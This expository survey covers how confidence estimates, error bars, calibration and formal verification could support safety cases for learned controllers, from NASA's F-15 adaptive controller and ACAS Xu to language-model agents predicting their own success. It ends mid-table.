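# Confidence estimates and interpretability in the safety assurance of learned controllers

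## What a safety argument for a learned controller must show

A learned controller is a machine-learning system whose outputs are actions or commands, such as a correction to an aircraft's rudder, a braking force, or the next click of a program that works on its user's computer. Engineers choose the system's form, usually an artificial neural network, but do not write rules for its behaviour. A training procedure adjusts the network's numerical parameters until its outputs fit a set of examples or score highly in trials. Safety assurance, a much older discipline, aims at justified confidence that a system's risk of harm is acceptably low. Its methods were developed for machines that people designed part by part, and they fit trained networks badly. Confidence estimates and interpretability methods might help. Confidence estimates give a number or range for how likely each output is to be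 right, or how far off it may be. Interpretability methods explain single outputs or inspect the computation inside the network.

One physical example is a much-studied neural version of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision avoidance system. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* describes it as a set of 45 networks with 300 neurons each (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Each network takes in five numbers that describe the state of the aircraft and scores five turn advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

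A software agent that books travel is also a learned controller. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, include such agents among the systems whose hazards engineers should analyse. The agent's commands are searches, form entries and payments. Its network is usually a large language model with billions of parameters, trained to predict text. A bad booking costs somebody a fare, which is far less serious than the collision between aircraft that a bad turn advisory can cause.

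The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and counts a system as safe when its risk is below what society tolerates for that use. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets this standard for a stated use. Its main claim for the collision-avoidance networks might be that, in a given class of airspace, faulty advisories cause fewer than some number of collisions per flight hour. Narrower claims about the sensors, the aircraft's response and the networks support the main claim. Each of these rests on further claims or on evidence, and the claim about the networks is the hardest to support.

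### What testing can establish

The obvious evidence is a record of operation without failures. Suppose that failures arrive independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in n hours is then e^(−λn). To find the highest rate that such a record leaves plausible at the 95% level, set this chance to 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = (ln 20)/n ≈ 3/n.

A thousand hours without a failure thus support a bound of about 3 in 1,000 per hour, far above what aviation regulators accept. They want failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to be so improbable that none is expected in the whole operating life of all aircraft of a type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights of about 90 minutes, which gives a target of roughly 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. By the formula, the test would have to run for 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about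 340,000 years, or 340 years with a thousand copies running in parallel. Bloomfield and Rushby use a weaker standard and still find the testing infeasible. They calculate that n hours without a failure, with no other information, give only even odds of surviving another n hours, and meeting even this standard would take about 115,000 years of testing.

The target rate for cars is in the same range. Human drivers in the United States have a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles. A tenfold improvement would mean about one per billion miles, which at 30 miles an hour is about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that the public would accept that rate, and think a target 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers is plausible. That would be between 3 × 10⁻⁹ and 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ fatal accidents per hour.

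The travel agent looks easier. If its users can accept one bad booking in a thousand, the same formula requires about 3,000 correct bookings in a row, which a company could arrange. But the formula holds only if the test cases are a random sample of real use, whoever judges the results does so correctly, and the future resembles the past. A software update can break the last condition. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that statistically valid testing might suffice for applications with modest stakes, but add that the usual benchmarks for AI systems do not qualify.

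Learned systems are also far from the error rates that safety-critical systems need. George Pappas, the University of Pennsylvania engineer who chaired the National Academies committee, says that machine-learning researchers may be content with 95 or 97 percent performance, whereas in safety-critical systems "we'd like errors of 10⁻⁹" (quoted in Frueh, 2025, *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*). At face value, these error rates differ by a factor of 30 to 50 million. The comparison is rough, because accuracy is a share of outputs, the aviation target is a rate per hour, and Pappas gives no unit for his figure. For example, a component that produces one output a second and gets 97% of them right makes 108 errors an hour, but most may do no harm because the next output corrects them. Still, no plausible conversion closes the gap, which the committee judges "essentially impossible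 to bridge through statistical learning alone".

### Understanding the design

Aircraft makers win certification by giving the regulator more than test hours. In what Bloomfield and Rushby call the dependability perspective, engineers identify the hazards, derive requirements that remove or contain them, turn the requirements into a specification (a precise statement of what the system should do or must never do) and build to it. They must then show that the specification captures the requirements, that the implementation meets the specification, and that any code which serves no requirement, such as the unused part of a software library, does no harm. All of this depends on people being able to explain why the system behaves as it does.

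Suppose the review leaves assessors 95% confident that the system contains no faults. A method called conservative Bayesian inference distributes the other 5% in whatever way gives the least favorable conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that, with this prior confidence, n hours without a failure support a forecast of about 10n more. Even in the worst case, the chance of no failure in those 10n hours is at least 96%. Without the review, starting from a flat prior over failure rates (which reproduces the even odds above), the chance is 1 in 11. Almost all of the 96% comes from the prior confidence, since a system without faults never fails, and the tests add about one percentage point.

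The remaining evidence can then accumulate in service. A new aircraft type might fly 10⁵ hours in its first year, so 10⁴ hours of testing can justify operating for that year, and the year's record helps to justify the next. The safety engineer Philip Koopman objects to this bootstrapping when it rests on tests and accumulated experience alone, but Bloomfield and Rushby report that he accepts it where justified prior confidence comes first.

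A trained network offers no such starting point. Its behaviour comes from weights that an optimisation procedure set by trial, and the National Academies committee notes that engineers cannot inspect those weights to find errors or gaps in what the training data covered. In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, Goodloe, of NASA's Langley Research Center, describes an earlier problem, the lack of a specification. The developers of a bird classifier may have gigabytes of labelled pictures but no statement of what makes something a hummingbird. Without a specification, engineers have nothing to check the implementation against. The usual measures of test coverage also lose their meaning. For the most critical aviation software, tests must drive every decision in the program to each of its possible outcomes. The common counterpart for a network is a set of tests that activates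 every neuron, but this is easy to achieve and engineers learn little from it.

The missing specification and the unreadable design are separate problems, and ACAS Xu has only the second. Engineers know how to build conventional collision avoidance systems, so, as Goodloe argues, they can write down what the networks must do. For the travel agent, they can write down some prohibitions, such as never spending more than the user's limit, but they can hardly specify in full what makes an itinerary good.

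Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that engineers should put as little trust as possible in the learned part and surround it with simpler components that check its behaviour. They contrast this with what they call the trustworthiness perspective, in which engineers seek assurance for the learned part itself through careful training, restrictions and examination. They treat the two as ends of a spectrum because a component that checks a self-driving car's actions must itself perceive the road, and perception good enough for this generally relies on machine learning.

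### Verifying a network and explaining it

The hope that engineers could recover the missing understanding predates today's networks. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, written in 2013 by Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarised a common view that black-box testing gives some confidence in a system, and that inspecting how the system works gives people more ways to check its reliability. On this view, many of the most useful AI methods are among the least transparent, and logic-based systems are generally easier to inspect than statistical ones. This suggests investing in transparent methods and in making opaque ones more transparent.

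Muehlhauser suggested that a logical system with 200 rules may be easier to understand than a Bayesian network (a graph of variables linked by conditional probabilities) with 200 nodes. He doubted that this would still be true with 100,000 rules and 100,000 nodes, since one can at least query the Bayesian network for the probability it assigns to a given statement. So the kind of method may matter less than the system's size, and a system can be too large for anyone to understand even if every part of it can be inspected.

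He then put the common view to Armando Tacchella, a computer scientist at the University of Genoa who had proved properties of small trained networks with Luca Pulina in 2009. In MIRI's *Armando Tacchella on Safety in Future AI Systems*, Tacchella describes their method for showing that the output stays within a safe interval for every input in a given range. Exact reasoning about the network's curved activation functions is undecidable in general, so the method replaces the network with a coarser function that maps whole intervals of inputs to intervals guaranteed to contain the outputs. If the coarse version stays within the safe bounds, so does the network. If it does not, the method tests actual inputs from the interval where the check failed. If one of them breaks the bound, the network is faulty. Otherwise, the violation came from the coarseness, and the method repeats the check with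 finer intervals.

For example, the procedure can prove that f(x) = x − x² stays between −0.5 and 0.5 for every x between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic subtracts the range of x² from the range of x as if the two varied independently, so it returns −1 to 1, which exceeds the bounds even though no actual output does. Splitting the inputs in half gives −0.25 to 0.5 for the lower half, which passes, and −0.5 to 0.75 for the upper half, which fails. Splitting the upper half again gives −0.0625 to 0.5 and −0.25 to 0.4375, which both pass. The three passing pieces together prove the property for all of the infinitely many inputs.

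Muehlhauser asked whether such a proof makes the network more transparent. Tacchella answered that the method provides no explanation if an explanation has to identify which reasoning rule a neuron or group of neurons implements. He said it does establish whether the network's behaviour meets a specification, and where the behaviour falls short, the counterexamples show the designers where to collect more data. This gives a safety case some help, because a proof can support its claim about the network's behaviour even if nobody can interpret the weights.

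The results of the 2026 verification competition show what verification tools can do today. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The best tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding counterexamples in 1,182. ACAS Xu contributed 186 of the problems, each with a limit of just under two minutes. In the original study, some ACAS Xu problems took days and some never finished.

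The success rate makes the field look stronger than it is, because proposers chose problems to fit the tools and the computing budget. Most of the networks are small. The largest has 138 million parameters, and the proposers of the vision-transformer problems cut those networks down to two or three layers. Many of the properties are forms of local robustness, which requires the network's answer to stay the same when the input changes slightly. In one set, the slight change is a camera movement of about a hundredth of a millimetre. Bloomfield and Rushby object that robustness is the wrong target, because a car needs accurate perception and a robust network can still give the same wrong answer for a whole range of similar inputs.

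The prospects for verification are worse for large models. The National Academies committee places verification orders of magnitude behind current perception systems, and does not consider it feasible to scale existing methods to foundation models, the large pre-trained networks on which software agents run. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) gives a reason for language models. A verifier that can only query the model, and must cover every input up to a certain length, may need as many queries as there are inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ inputs ten tokens long. Proofs become possible again if someone can describe the relevant inputs with a compact rule, but this is hard to do for the inputs an agent may receive from a user, a web page or an airline's booking form.

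### The two tools in a safety case

Confidence estimates would work while the system runs. The National Academies committee wants a self-driving car's perception component to be able to signal high uncertainty, so that the car slows down and takes more pictures. NASA engineers have built a tool of this kind for a neural flight controller. A component that is wrong 3% of the time might be acceptable if nearly all of its wrong outputs triggered a warning and something safer then took over. The danger is missed failures, which are bad outputs without a warning. False alarms, which are warnings about acceptable outputs, are also a problem, because a car that keeps slowing down unnecessarily is of little use.

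Interpretability could also flag individual outputs, but it could be more useful for supplying some of the understanding that conventional assurance gets from the design. Some people who work on assurance are sceptical. Goodloe accepts that a recorder for accident investigators, or a view of the internals for developers, is sound engineering, but finds it unclear what either adds to assurance. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge progress in matching groups of artificial neurons to concepts, but consider it still some way from the understanding they require.

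Confidence estimates and interpretability, alone or together, may be able to flag outputs that should not be trusted. A safety case can rely on those flags only if it also has a bound on the failures that raise no warning. Showing that a tool catches most failures does not by itself provide that bound.

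## Error bars on a controller's output

The simplest confidence estimate is a range around a single number. Suppose a network outputs a rudder correction of 2 degrees, and a second calculation gives a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.5 degrees. If the calculation is sound, the correction the aircraft needed will lie inside such ranges 95% of the time. Engineers draw the range as an error bar or, for an output that changes over time, as a band around a curve. NASA developed an early example for its Intelligent Flight Control System, a research programme that tested whether neural networks could help a pilot control a damaged F-15 fighter.

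### A network that learns in flight

Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* describes the controller. The pilot's stick movements go into a reference model, a set of equations for how a well-behaved aircraft would respond. A fixed inverse model then calculates the control-surface positions that should produce the desired motion. If a surface jams, the inverse model no longer fits the aircraft, and the aircraft's motion departs from the reference. Conventional feedback corrects part of the difference, and a neural network learns to correct the rest.

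The controller uses a sigma-pi network. Its output is a weighted sum, w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + …, in which each b is a fixed function of the sensor readings and commands, and only the weights change. The learning rule adjusts each weight in proportion to the current error and to its b, and a damping term stops the weights from growing without limit. The flown aircraft updated the weights every 0.0125 seconds. *The NASA F-15 Intelligent Flight Control Systems* calls the method "direct adaptive" because the network reduces the error without information about what caused it.

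Learning in flight makes the assurance problem harder. *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* (Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues) explains that aviation software must behave in service as it did in testing, but in an emergency the network will have weights that nobody has tested. Engineers would have to prove that the learning always settles on a good solution, quickly and without becoming unstable, and such proofs are rarely available. In 2004, *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers* (Gupta and Schumann) proposed monitoring the network instead, with a confidence tool that draws a 95% band around the correction while the network learns.

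### Deriving the error bar

Gupta and Schumann compute the band from the training data so far and the network's weights, assuming that errors are normally distributed. They use a Bayesian calculation, in which the weights are treated as unknown and each possible setting of them is given a probability based on the data.

Let f(x, w) be the network's output for input x and weights w. Assume that each observed value is t = f(x, w) + ε, where ε is random noise with variance σ². A prior distribution p(w) assigns probabilities to the weights before any data arrive. After a set of observations D, Bayes' rule gives the posterior distribution

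p(w | D) ∝ p(w) × exp(−Σ(tᵢ − f(xᵢ, w))² / 2σ²).

Weights that fit the observations badly get little probability. Let w* be the most probable setting and S the covariance matrix that describes how far the posterior spreads around it. For a new input, let g be the list of rates at which the output changes with each weight. A small change δ in the weights changes the output by g·δ, so the spread of the weights gives the output a variance of gᵀSg. The new observation also has its own random noise, which is independent of the weights, so the two variances add:

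predictive variance = σ² + gᵀSg.

The first term is noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world. The second is ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data. More data can reduce only the second. The 95% range is f(x, w*) plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the sum of the two terms. For a sigma-pi network, g is the list of b values and the formula for the output's variance is exact. For networks with several layers, the formula is an approximation.

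The smallest possible network, y = wx, shows how the terms behave. If the noise variance is 0.04, four observations at x = 1, with no prior preference for any value of w, give w a posterior variance of 0.04/4 = 0.01. The ignorance term is then 0.01x².

| Observations at x = 1 | New input | Noise | Ignorance | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | x = 1 | 0.04 | 0.01 | ±0.44 |
| 4 | x = 10 | 0.04 | 1.00 | ±2.0 |
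| 400 | x = 1 | 0.04 | 0.0001 | ±0.39 |
| 400 | x = 10 | 0.04 | 0.01 | ±0.44 |

With four observations, the range is more than four times as wide at x = 10 as at x = 1, because the effect of any error in w grows with x. A hundred times more data removes nearly all of this difference, but no amount of data brings the range below ±0.39. An engineer needs a better sensor to narrow the range at x = 1, but more data would help at x = 10.

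The width also depends on what the engineer assumes about the noise. Jacklin and colleagues see a strength in NASA's tool having only two tuning parameters, which engineers can compute from preliminary information about the process and measurement noise. But if an engineer sets the noise variance in the example to 0.01 when it is really 0.04, both terms shrink by a factor of four and the range by a factor of two. The supposed 95% range then contains the observed value only about 67% of the time.

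### NASA's simulations

Gupta and Schumann report three simulated F-15 runs. In each, the pilot gives a command after 1.5 seconds. On the undamaged aircraft, the network makes a small correction, and the error band widens while the network adapts and then narrows again. In the other two runs, a control surface sticks at 1.5 seconds, at a different angle in each. The corrections are much larger and the band is much wider. In one of these runs, the output swings in large waves inside a very wide band, and Gupta and Schumann found that the damage had brought the aircraft close to the limit of stability.

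In 2005, Gupta, Guenther and colleagues simulated the failure of a canard (a small surface in front of the wing) at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75. The band was narrow before the failure and widened substantially after it. Later pilot commands still changed the network's weights, but the band was much narrower, which the researchers take as a clear sign that the network was learning to cope with the failure.

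The band therefore moved in the right direction in these four runs, but four runs are too few to estimate how often it would miss a failure. The paper sets no threshold at which the band would trigger a warning and does not compare the band with simpler signals. In the runs with a stuck surface, the correction was much larger than on the undamaged aircraft, so a simple limit on its size might have flagged the same runs.

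The canard run also shows a delay. According to Gupta and colleagues, the failure became apparent when the pilot moved the stick one way and then the other. Error bars calculated from past data cannot reflect a failure before the data show its effects, and with the standard formula they may not reflect it even then. In the example y = wx, the posterior variance depends on the inputs and the assumed noise but not on the observed values, so observations that contradict the old weight do not widen the error bars. Error bars can widen after a failure if the inputs move into a region with little data, if the calculation re-estimates the noise from recent errors, or if it gives old data less weight.

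In 2012, He, Lee and Davies measured the error rates of a different tool on a simulator from the same programme. In *Towards Validation of an Adaptive Flight Control Simulation Using Statistical Emulation*, they trained a Bayesian model on 867 runs to predict from the controller's settings whether a simulated flight would become unstable. The simulator was an early prototype that often failed to stabilise the aircraft, and 62 of the 100 other runs used for testing were failures. The model missed 3 of these failures and raised false alarms on 8 of the 38 successful runs. Because the test included so few failures, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 13.5%. Every run also used the same pilot commands, starting altitude and starting speed, so the result does not extend to other manoeuvres.

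### From a 95% band to a guarantee

NASA had several uses in mind for the confidence tool. Jacklin and colleagues suggest that it could monitor the network in flight, start and stop learning and, with modification, guarantee a maximum network error for certification. In *Performance Monitoring and Assessment of Neuro-Adaptive Controllers for Aerospace Applications*, Gupta, Guenther and colleagues planned to pass information about the aircraft's handling to the flight planner, which on the F-15 was the pilot.

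The guarantee is by far the most demanding of these uses. At 80 outputs a second, the true value would fall outside even a perfectly accurate 95% band 14,400 times an hour. Most of these errors would be small and brief. But to reduce such misses to one in 10⁹ hours, engineers would have to widen the band from about 2 standard deviations to about 8. The figure of 8 depends entirely on the assumption that errors follow a normal distribution even at such extremes, which no feasible number of simulations could check.

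Researchers on the programme also developed a confidence estimate for the network in the first-generation controller, a Dynamic Cell Structure, which adds units as it learns. SpaceNews reported that NASA had evaluated this controller in flight. *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* (Liu, Cukic and colleagues, 2006) attaches a confidence measure, the validity index, to each of the network's outputs. *Performance Estimation of a Neural Network-Based Controller* (Schumann and Liu, 2006) presents this index alongside the error bars for sigma-pi networks, and adds estimates of how strongly each weight affects the output and how well the data determine that weight.

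Liu and colleagues used the index for one of the network's two modes of learning and monitored whether learning was stable in the other. They also placed a detector for unfamiliar data in front of the network. They conclude that no single aspect of an adaptive system is likely to be a reliable indicator that it is working correctly.

### What protected the flown aircraft

The error-bar results for the second-generation controller come from simulation. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) describes how NASA prepared that controller for flight, and none of the safety monitors it describes uses a confidence estimate. The networks ran on a single processor with no backup. The engineers' main worry was a hardover, a faulty command that moves a control surface quickly in one direction and holds it there.

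The first monitor switched to the conventional controller when the aircraft left a set range of speeds, altitudes, angles and accelerations. In a simulated hardover that pitched the aircraft up, the monitor reacted too late. It disconnected the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a simulated roll hardover, the monitor never triggered.

The engineers then added a "floating limiter", which places a window around the network's command. The window follows the command at a slow drift rate. Inside the window, the command can change as fast as the control surfaces can move. A command that keeps moving in one direction reaches the edge of the window, where the limiter restricts it and stops the network from learning. If this lasts 0.1 to 0.25 seconds, depending on the axis, the conventional controller takes over. In the same simulated hardovers, the limiter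 held the acceleration to about 2.3 g.

The limiter also gave false alarms, disconnecting the network almost immediately in a few simulations of the largest failures. A narrow window suited an undamaged aircraft, but after a failure the network had to make large corrections, so the engineers gave the window different settings before, during and after the transition. They could tune these settings against measurable requirements, such as a maximum change of 2 g in vertical acceleration when the network disconnects. Because the limiter does not estimate whether a command is right, it restricts harmful commands even when the network's statistics are misleading, but it also lets a wrong command through if the command stays inside the window.

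Larson and colleagues also fed recorded pilot inputs from a flight into the simulator, and its response closely matched the real aircraft's. This match makes NASA's simulations of the aircraft more credible but does not test the error bars.

Bosworth's flight results show a risk that an error bar on the network's correction would not cover. NASA reprogrammed the canards to make the aircraft less stable and measured the phase margin, which is how much extra lag the control loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. At one severe setting, the margin was 17 degrees without the network and 46 degrees with it. But the network's weights kept changing when the pilot repeated a test manoeuvre, and one reached its preset limit. The aircraft then followed the reference model more closely, while its margin against high-frequency oscillation shrank. The learning rule did not use any measurement of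 that margin. An error bar describes how well the data determine the correction, so it could be narrow even when a better match to the reference brings the aircraft closer to instability.

### Estimating ignorance in larger networks

The covariance matrix S has a row and a column for every weight, so for a network with a million weights it would contain 10¹² numbers. Methods for larger networks therefore approximate the ignorance term.

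An ensemble consists of several networks that engineers train on the same task from different random starting weights. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell popularised the method for deep networks in 2017. Each network outputs a prediction and an estimate of the noise. The predictive variance is the average of the noise estimates plus the variance among the predictions, which is the ignorance term. If five networks each estimate a noise variance of 0.04 and predict 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0, the ignorance term is 0.004 and the 95% range is about 2.0 ± 0.41. If they instead predict 1, 3, 2, 0 and 4, the average is still 2, but the ignorance term is 2 and the range is about 2 ± 2.8. Engineers must train all five networks and run each of them for every output.

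Dropout sampling needs only one trained network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of neurons at each step. Gal and Ghahramani argued in 2016 that engineers could leave it on during use, run the same input many times, and treat the variation in the outputs as approximate Bayesian uncertainty. But the variation depends on how often neurons switch off. If the only weight in y = wx switches off in 10% of runs, with the usual rescaling of the other runs, the standard deviation is a third of the average output, however many examples the model was trained on. Unless designers adjust the dropout rate to the data, the variation can be a poor measure of how much the model has left to learn.

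Last-layer methods apply the Bayesian calculation only to the final set of weights and treat the earlier layers as fixed. The network's output is then a weighted sum of learned features, much as a sigma-pi network's output is a weighted sum of fixed functions. With 512 features, the covariance matrix has about 262,000 entries, which is easy to compute. But the method ignores uncertainty about the earlier layers. If those layers produce the same features for an unfamiliar runway as for a familiar one, both get the same error bar.

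In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues at Google compared all three kinds of method on data increasingly unlike the training data. Ensembles did best on most measures, and about five networks gave most of the benefit. But every method's uncertainty estimates got worse as the data moved further from the training data, which is when a controller would most need them.

### When the model family is wrong

All of these calculations assume that some setting of the weights comes close to the truth. The posterior divides all of its probability among the available settings and assigns none to the possibility that they are all wrong.

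Suppose the true relation is y = x², but the engineers fit y = wx to 10,000 observations spread evenly between x = 0 and x = 1, again with noise variance 0.04. The best weight is 0.75, which fits fairly well over that interval. The posterior variance of w is about 0.000012, so the ignorance term is almost zero. At x = 3, the model predicts 2.25 with a 95% range of about ±0.39, but the true average is 9. More data from this interval would only narrow the posterior around the wrong weight. An ensemble would not help either, because every network of the form y = wx would learn nearly the same weight from these data and make nearly the same predictions.

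A more flexible network could represent x² between 0 and 1, but the data would still not determine its output at x = 3. Whether the error bar is wide enough there depends on how much variety the prior or the ensemble allows. He and colleagues observe that neural networks which interpolate between simulator runs typically underestimate the uncertainty about the simulator's behaviour at untested points. They chose a statistical model that represents this uncertainty explicitly, and divided the inputs into regions because no single smooth model fitted every region.

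Even a suitable family of models can give a narrow error bar around a wrong value if training stops at a poor set of weights. In a network with several layers, the training error can have many local minima, and training may settle in one that isn't the lowest. The standard calculation bases the width of the error bar on how steeply the error rises around that point, so a steep rise gives a narrow bar even when different weights would fit far better. Jacklin and colleagues acknowledge that NASA's tool cannot distinguish such a local minimum from the best solution overall.

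Engineers can look for such mistakes by comparing each range with the value they later observe. If 95% ranges contain only 70% of these values, the noise estimate, the family of models or the training is at fault. In the x² example, observations at x = 3 would expose the error immediately, but further observations between 0 and 1 would barely reveal it, however many there were.

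## Calibration and guaranteed coverage

If 95% ranges contain only 70% of the values that engineers later observe, the ranges are badly calibrated. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency. For a network that chooses one of several options and attaches a probability that the choice is right, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

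P(choice is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

Confidence estimates are calibrated if, for example, 80% of the outputs with 80% confidence are right. Calibration does not require confidence to differ between right and wrong outputs, but a warning based on confidence is useful only if it does.

### Calibration and ranking

Suppose two models each produce 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. Model A gives a confidence of 90% every time. Model B gives 99% on 800 outputs, of which 792 are right, and 54% on the other 200, of which 108 are right. Both models are calibrated, because their confidence matches how often they are right. But if a monitor raises a warning when confidence is below, for example, 80%, it would flag none of A's outputs and 200 of B's, including 92 of B's 100 errors.

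| Model and threshold | Warnings | Failures caught | Missed failures | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, warning below 60% | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| A, warning below 95% | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 900 |
| B, warning below 60% | 200 | 92 | 8 | 108 |

No threshold makes A's confidence useful. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado et al., 2019) makes the same point in general terms: a model that gives the overall base rate for every input is perfectly calibrated but uninformative.

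The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. A scores 0.5, which is no better than chance, and B scores 0.90.

Ranking can also be good when calibration is bad. If B gave confidences of 60% and 50% instead of 99% and 54%, a threshold of 55% would still catch the same 92 failures. But engineers would need separate data to find out that 1% of the outputs above the threshold are wrong. They need this figure for the safety case because it is the failure rate among outputs without a warning, and a calibrated B provides it directly.

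Most studies measure calibration by the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort outputs into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of outputs in its bin. Both A and B have an ECE of zero. Because the ECE is an average, it can hide a large gap in a small bin. If 1% of outputs have a confidence of 95% and half of them are right, they add 0.0045 to the ECE. For high-risk applications, Guo and colleagues suggest looking at the largest gap in any bin instead.

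The Brier score reflects both calibration and ranking. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the confidence and y is 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, so B, at 0.058, does better than A, at 0.09. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is lowest when p = q. A forecaster therefore cannot improve the expected score by misstating the probability, and statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

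### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues compared a small 1998 network design with a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of pictures in 100 classes. The small network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The large network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. They attribute this overconfidence to the training loss, which can still be lowered by raising the network's confidence in the correct labels after it classifies almost every training picture correctly. In one training run, the error on test pictures fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities got worse.

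Temperature scaling corrects such overconfidence after training. The network computes a number z for each option, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

The temperature T is normally 1. To calibrate the network, engineers keep the weights fixed and choose the T that best fits a set of held-out examples. With two options and logits of 4 and 0, the network's confidence in the preferred option is 98% at a temperature of 1 and 88% at a temperature of 2. Changing the temperature does not change which option is preferred. With only two options, it also does not change how outputs rank by confidence, so temperature scaling cannot turn model A into model B. Guo and colleagues found that this single adjustment often worked better than more elaborate corrections.

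Their method assumes that the held-out examples and the later inputs come from the same distribution. Ovadia and colleagues tested temperature scaling on images that broke this assumption, using 16 kinds of distortion at five intensities. The ECE stayed low under mild distortion but rose sharply as the distortion grew. When they trained networks on handwritten digits, most of the methods they compared also gave high confidence on pictures that contained no digits.

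Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that several newer image networks are underconfident rather than overconfident on familiar data. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, classified 86.2% of ImageNet pictures correctly with an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer classified 81.8% correctly with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer.

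When the researchers corrupted the pictures, accuracy fell relative to confidence. The newer networks had been underconfident, which offset some of this change, so their expected calibration error (ECE) improved without temperature scaling. Temperature scaling removes that underconfidence. For the EVA network, it raised ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two most severe of five corruption levels. Calibrating a network on familiar conditions can therefore make its confidence less reliable in unfamiliar ones.

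Artificial corruptions may be a poor guide to real changes in data. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues therefore trained 420 models on eight tasks with natural shifts, such as new hospital scanners, different tissue stains and new locations for wildlife cameras, in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025). For single networks, adding unrelated photographs of textures to the calibration data, about one for every ten ordinary examples, improved calibration under shift, even for mammograms, but often worsened it on familiar data. For ensembles, the photographs often worsened calibration under shift as well. The best results overall came from ensembles of networks that started from large pre-trained models, with each network calibrated separately before the researchers combined them.

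The method proposed in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) had a lower ECE than most alternatives at every corruption level on two image datasets. Such results help engineers choose a method, but they do not bound how badly calibrated it may be under an untested change.

### Language models and their own errors

A language model can state its confidence in words. Researchers can also calculate a confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to each token, but companies often withhold these, so many recent studies ask the model to state its confidence as a number.

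ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% can expect a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103. One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. The researchers treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but higher accuracy also lowers it, so a good score does not by itself show that a model can identify its own errors.

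*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) gives more direct evidence from an audit of question-answering agents. In the condition with buried evidence, GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of 90 or more on 118 of 123 answers. Those 118 answers had an average confidence of 98.4%, but only 81% were right. Four of the other five answers were wrong. A warning triggered by confidence below 90 would have caught 4 of the 26 wrong answers, with one false alarm. The confidence levels stated by Anthropic's Fable 5 were more spread out.

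On harder problems, confidence can be much too high and still carry information. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. They excluded 13 that were already solved or badly posed. The model gave itself an average chance of 62% on the remaining 87 and solved 9 (10%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by forecasting 50% on every problem.

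The AUROC was 0.714, however. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it had assigned at least a 75% chance of success, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could use these estimates to decide which problems to try first, but not to predict how many attempts would succeed. Even the ranking is uncertain, because there were only nine successes and some of the problems were solved with the same proof strategy.

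### Agents that predict success

For a controller, it matters more whether an agent can predict the outcome of a whole series of actions. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to existing software. A second agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success. In one condition it saw only the task and the existing code, and in another it reviewed the finished code change.

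| Model | Tasks solved | Average prediction after the attempt | AUROC before the attempt | AUROC after the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
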